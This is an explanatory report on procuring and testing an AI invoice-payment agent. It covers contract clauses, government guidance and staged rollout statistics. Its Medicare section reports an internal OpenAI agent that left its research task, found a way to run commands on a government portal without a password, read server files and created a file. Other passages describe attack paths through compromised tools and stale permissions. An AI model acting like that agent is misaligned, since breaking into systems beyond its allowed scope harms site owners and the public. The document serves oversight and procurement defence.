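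The buyer can't produce all the evidence alone either, because it can't see how the developer trained the model and may not have the vendor's code. It makes sense to divide the work like this:

| Who | What they are best placed to show | What the buyer needs from them |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How well the model resists attacks, and when the developer will change or retire it | Recent attack results with the number of attempts allowed, and a model version that stays fixed |
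| Agent vendor | What the harness, prompts and tools do, and which outside services they use | A list of components, the tools' code or an independent inspection of it, and records of failed test runs |
| Buyer | What the agent can reach, and what its real mail looks like | Its own permissions, ledger procedures and bank limits, and tests of the whole system |

Without the last of these tests, each party may rely on another's work while nobody checks the combination.

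The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, tried to write a similar division into its contracts. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a June draft with separate duties for the companies that train the model, host it, configure it for a particular use and deliver the product. GSA later dropped these roles. Will reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) that the final clause applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data. This is simpler, but a firm that wrote the payment tool and never saw the buyer's data would seem to have no duties under the clause, even if the tool worked badly.

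### The six agencies' advice

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including the Australian Signals Directorate, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, never to give them broad or unrestricted access, and to have a person approve any high-impact action beforehand.

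Read plainly, this rules out an agent that pays £4 million a day by itself. The company could argue that a list of approved payees makes each payment low-risk, but the daily total is still large. The agencies would presumably prefer an agent that prepares payments for a clerk. They also suggest considering alternatives to an agent, including dropping low-value work. One alternative would be a conventional program that pays invoices arriving in a standard format, which would leave the agent with fewer payments to get wrong.

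The agencies recommend testing the agent with different levels of autonomy, tools, models and access to things like web search, both with and without other agents present. They also recommend sampling several responses to the same prompt, so that testers see what the agent can do as well as what it usually does. If the vendor tested the invoice agent with four tools and the buyer adds a calendar, the vendor's results don't cover the new combination.

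The guidance directs buyers to American advice on software bills of materials, which are lists of the components in a product. The invoice agent's list would include the harness, any skills and the code libraries they use. When somebody discovers a fault in one of these, the company can check the list to see whether its agent is affected. The list is less useful for the hosted ledger, because the hosting firm can change the service without changing its name.

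The agencies warn about permissions that software checks only at start-up. In their example, a customer support agent includes a scheduling component from another firm, and the organisation grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker later compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on the stored approval, the attacker can use account-management functions that should require a new check for each request. The attacker can then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

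An agent's permissions can become outdated during a single run or over months. A buyer can test for changes during a run by withdrawing a supplier's approval halfway through and checking whether the next payment still goes through. For an example of the slower change, suppose an organisation reviewed a procurement agent's permissions only when it first deployed the agent, and other agents later came to trust its output. An attacker who compromises one minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Preventing this calls for a new permissions review whenever somebody connects another system to the agent.

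These examples are invented, and the guidance doesn't rank its more than 100 recommendations by importance or specify how many test runs are enough or what failure rate is acceptable. The agencies admit that current evaluations capture real conditions only partly and that small changes in wording can alter the results. They think these gaps make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Their advice to restrict access is therefore more persuasive than their advice on testing, since a buyer can restrict access without trusting any evaluation.

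### Taking the invoice agent through a purchase

The agencies recommend deploying agents in phases, with more access and autonomy in each, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or scale back the deployment. The invoice company could do this in four stages, illustrated below with invented figures.

Before signing, the company asks the vendor for:

- the component list, including every outside service the agent contacts
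- the exact versions of the model, harness and prompts that the vendor tested
- complete trajectories from failed test runs, which are more informative than a pass rate
- a recent attack test on the whole agent, with the number of attempts and the share of scenarios broken
- the vendor's procedure for updates and for reporting incidents.

The contract should commit the vendor to the tested version and require notice before any change. It should also let the buyer run its own attack tests and keep the logs. If the vendor won't show its code, the buyer can put its own gate between the agent and the bank. The buyer can then inspect the gate's code, which matters most for payments.

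**Acceptance tests** use the buyer's own configuration, with copies of the mailbox and ledger and a simulated bank. The company runs 3,000 fresh invoices, including some that clerks once queried or rejected. It also sends forbidden requests to the gate, cuts the bank connection during a payment, and has testers act as the thief.

Both sides should agree on the pass mark beforehand, and it can allow some failures. If an agent fails on average once in 10,000 runs, a 3,000-run test that allows no failures would reject it about 26% of the time. Allowing one failure would cut that to about 4%, but the assurance would be weaker, because one failure in 3,000 runs gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.16% on the failure rate, instead of 0.1% with no failures.

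**In the shadow period**, the agent reads live mail and proposes payments but has no authority to make them. Clerks keep paying invoices without first seeing the agent's proposals, and a program compares the proposals with the clerks' payments. If they differ on 1% of invoices, someone will have to investigate 100 cases a day, including some in which the clerk was wrong.

After 20 days the company has 200,000 proposals. If errors are independent, up to 12 proposals could be wrong and the results would still support a failure rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. However, the agent and the clerk might both accept the same doctored invoice, and their agreement would count as a success. The agent also never handles a payment that fails halfway, and a thief who knows about the shadow period has good reason to wait until it ends.

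**Capped live use** exposes the agent to the real bank and to suppliers' replies. The company might let it pay up to 100 invoices a day, worth at most £50,000 in total, so that three days of unnoticed fraud could cost at most £150,000. Sixty days would produce only 6,000 payments, far too few to confirm a failure rate of one in 10,000. The stage must still last longer than it takes to discover mistakes. If suppliers take about a month to report a wrong payment, a two-week trial would end before the first complaint.

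| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for more access | Condition for less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance tests | Work on copies | At most one wrong payment in 3,000, and the gate refuses every forbidden request | The company returns a failed agent to the vendor |
| Shadow period | Read live mail and propose payments | At most 12 wrong proposals in 200,000 | A new model or harness restarts the count |
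| Capped live use | Pay approved suppliers up to £50,000 a day | Sixty days in which staff can explain every difference between the ledger and the bank statement | Any payment to an unapproved account |
| Full use | Pay approved suppliers up to £5 million a day | None | Any payment to an unapproved account, six or more wrong payments in a day, or a new model or harness |

The two conditions about wrong payments call for different responses. At one failure in 10,000 runs, the company should expect about one wrong payment a day. Six or more would happen by chance on only about one day in 1,700, so six in a day is a good reason to return to the capped stage and investigate. A payment to an unapproved account should be impossible, so a single one means something the company relied on is false, and it should stop all payments immediately.

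To be able to stop using the agent, the company needs to control the bank credentials itself, so that it can revoke them without calling the vendor. It also needs people who can still pay invoices by hand. If all the clerks have moved to other jobs after a year, the company may keep using an agent it no longer trusts because nobody else can do the work.

### What public buyers require

GSA's final AI clause, 552.239-7001, took effect on 19 October 2026. The law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says the clause covers agentic systems by name, along with chatbots and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. GSA issued the clause as a departure from its existing regulations, so officials can use it before the later formal rulemaking.

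The clause lets the government run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, and suspend use at any time. An agency could use this right to try prompt injection on an agent. The emphasis on bias reflects the clause's origins, which Crowell & Moring trace to a July 2025 executive order against buying models with "ideological biases" and to Office of Management and Budget guidance that December, which required more documentation and disclosure from AI contractors.

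The contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that weakens the model's safeguards, worsens its performance or makes its output more biased. An agent making 10,000 payments a day could make 70,000 in that time. The duty covers only changes for the worse, so a contractor who honestly regards a new model as an improvement might say nothing, although the buyer's test results no longer apply to it. The invoice company's contract is stricter because it requires notice of any change of version.

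The contractor must also report a material violation of the clause to the contracting officer within 72 hours. According to BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001*, an earlier draft would have required contractors to report cyber security incidents to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within the same period. An agent could make a costly mistake without anyone violating the clause, so a buyer should define reportable incidents by what happened, such as any payment to an unapproved account.

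Will's account of the final clause doesn't mention a duty to keep records of an agent's tool calls. Wiley says that where compliance depends on how the buyer configures the system, contractors must supply guidance, documentation and technical capability, which might include logging. An agency that wants to be able to trace how a wrong payment happened should explicitly ask for tool-call logs.

British and Australian agencies helped write the six-agency guidance, but suppliers have to follow it only if a contract or some other rule requires them to. It recommends keeping human-readable logs of an agent's tool use and preventing agents from editing their own logs. It also refers readers to the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. A public buyer in either country could copy these recommendations into a contract, preferably with specific numbers and deadlines.

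### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

Coker (2026) explains in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to study public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then turned to the Medicare statistics portal, where it found a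 way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

- **19 June:** The agent breaks into the portal.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs.
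- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** Staff find the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** Services Australia confirms the weakness, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre learns of it.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office learns of it.
- **24 September:** The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public.

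Anyone else who found the weakness could therefore have exploited it during the 83 days before OpenAI warned the site's owner. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. A rule requiring it to report within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the delay by nearly four weeks, but only better monitoring could have helped it find the breach sooner. Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold Security told Coker that if OpenAI couldn't see this in real time, other organisations should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring.

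A better purchase contract could not have protected Services Australia, because neither it nor anyone else had bought the agent. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the access happened "during internal training and evaluation", so there was no customer to notify or to run an acceptance test. Even if a customer had been using the agent, GSA's 72-hour rule would have required a report to the customer, not to the website's owner.

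The invoice agent can also harm people outside the contract between the company and its vendor. If it emails suppliers' bank details to a stranger, the suppliers need to know. The company should decide beforehand who will tell them and make sure the logs identify everyone affected. It should also find out whom to contact at its main suppliers, since OpenAI's warning was delayed for a day and a half in a public inbox.

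For everyone else, protection has to come from the law or the developer's own conduct. Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business* reports that OpenAI has since promised immediate incident reporting, though Des Viranna, a consultant quoted there, points out that such promises came only after the event. Albanese ordered a review of possible offences and new laws, and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. But a legal duty alone may not make notification prompt. Services Australia must report serious data breaches to a regulator, yet an audit cited in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that it reported 117 of 165 such breaches at least 50 days after learning of them.

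### Small firms and voluntary standards

A small buyer can't copy the four-stage purchase. A firm that receives 50 invoices a day would need 60 working days to collect 3,000 fresh ones and more than two years to collect 30,000. It could do better by buying a standard configuration that many other firms use, with the same narrow tools, so that the vendor can pool their results. The firm would then mainly need to check what differs in its own case, such as who can edit its ledger and what limits its bank enforces.

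Wallsten and Oh Lam note that compliance costs weigh more heavily on small vendors. They don't think large companies are about to take control of the rules, because the firms advising NIST come from many parts of the market, none concentrated enough to dictate a framework. Under GSA's clause, a small subcontractor that handles government data takes on many of the main contractor's duties. GSA softened some terms after companies objected. For instance, it limited a contractor's liability for system removal costs after a termination for cause to 25% of the order.

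Wallsten and Oh Lam predict that buyers, insurers and courts will make voluntary standards hard to avoid, which seems right for public purchasing. Wiley notes that GSA's clause overrides a contractor's own conflicting terms, so a vendor that wants the sale can't rely on them.

The prediction about courts is less certain. The six-agency guidance describes itself as general material and not legal advice, so a judge might give it little weight. But if courts did use it as the standard for reasonable care, any company whose agent makes large payments unattended would have to explain why it did not follow the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks. The invoice company should write that explanation before the agent goes live, and keep it with the test results and bank limits that support it.
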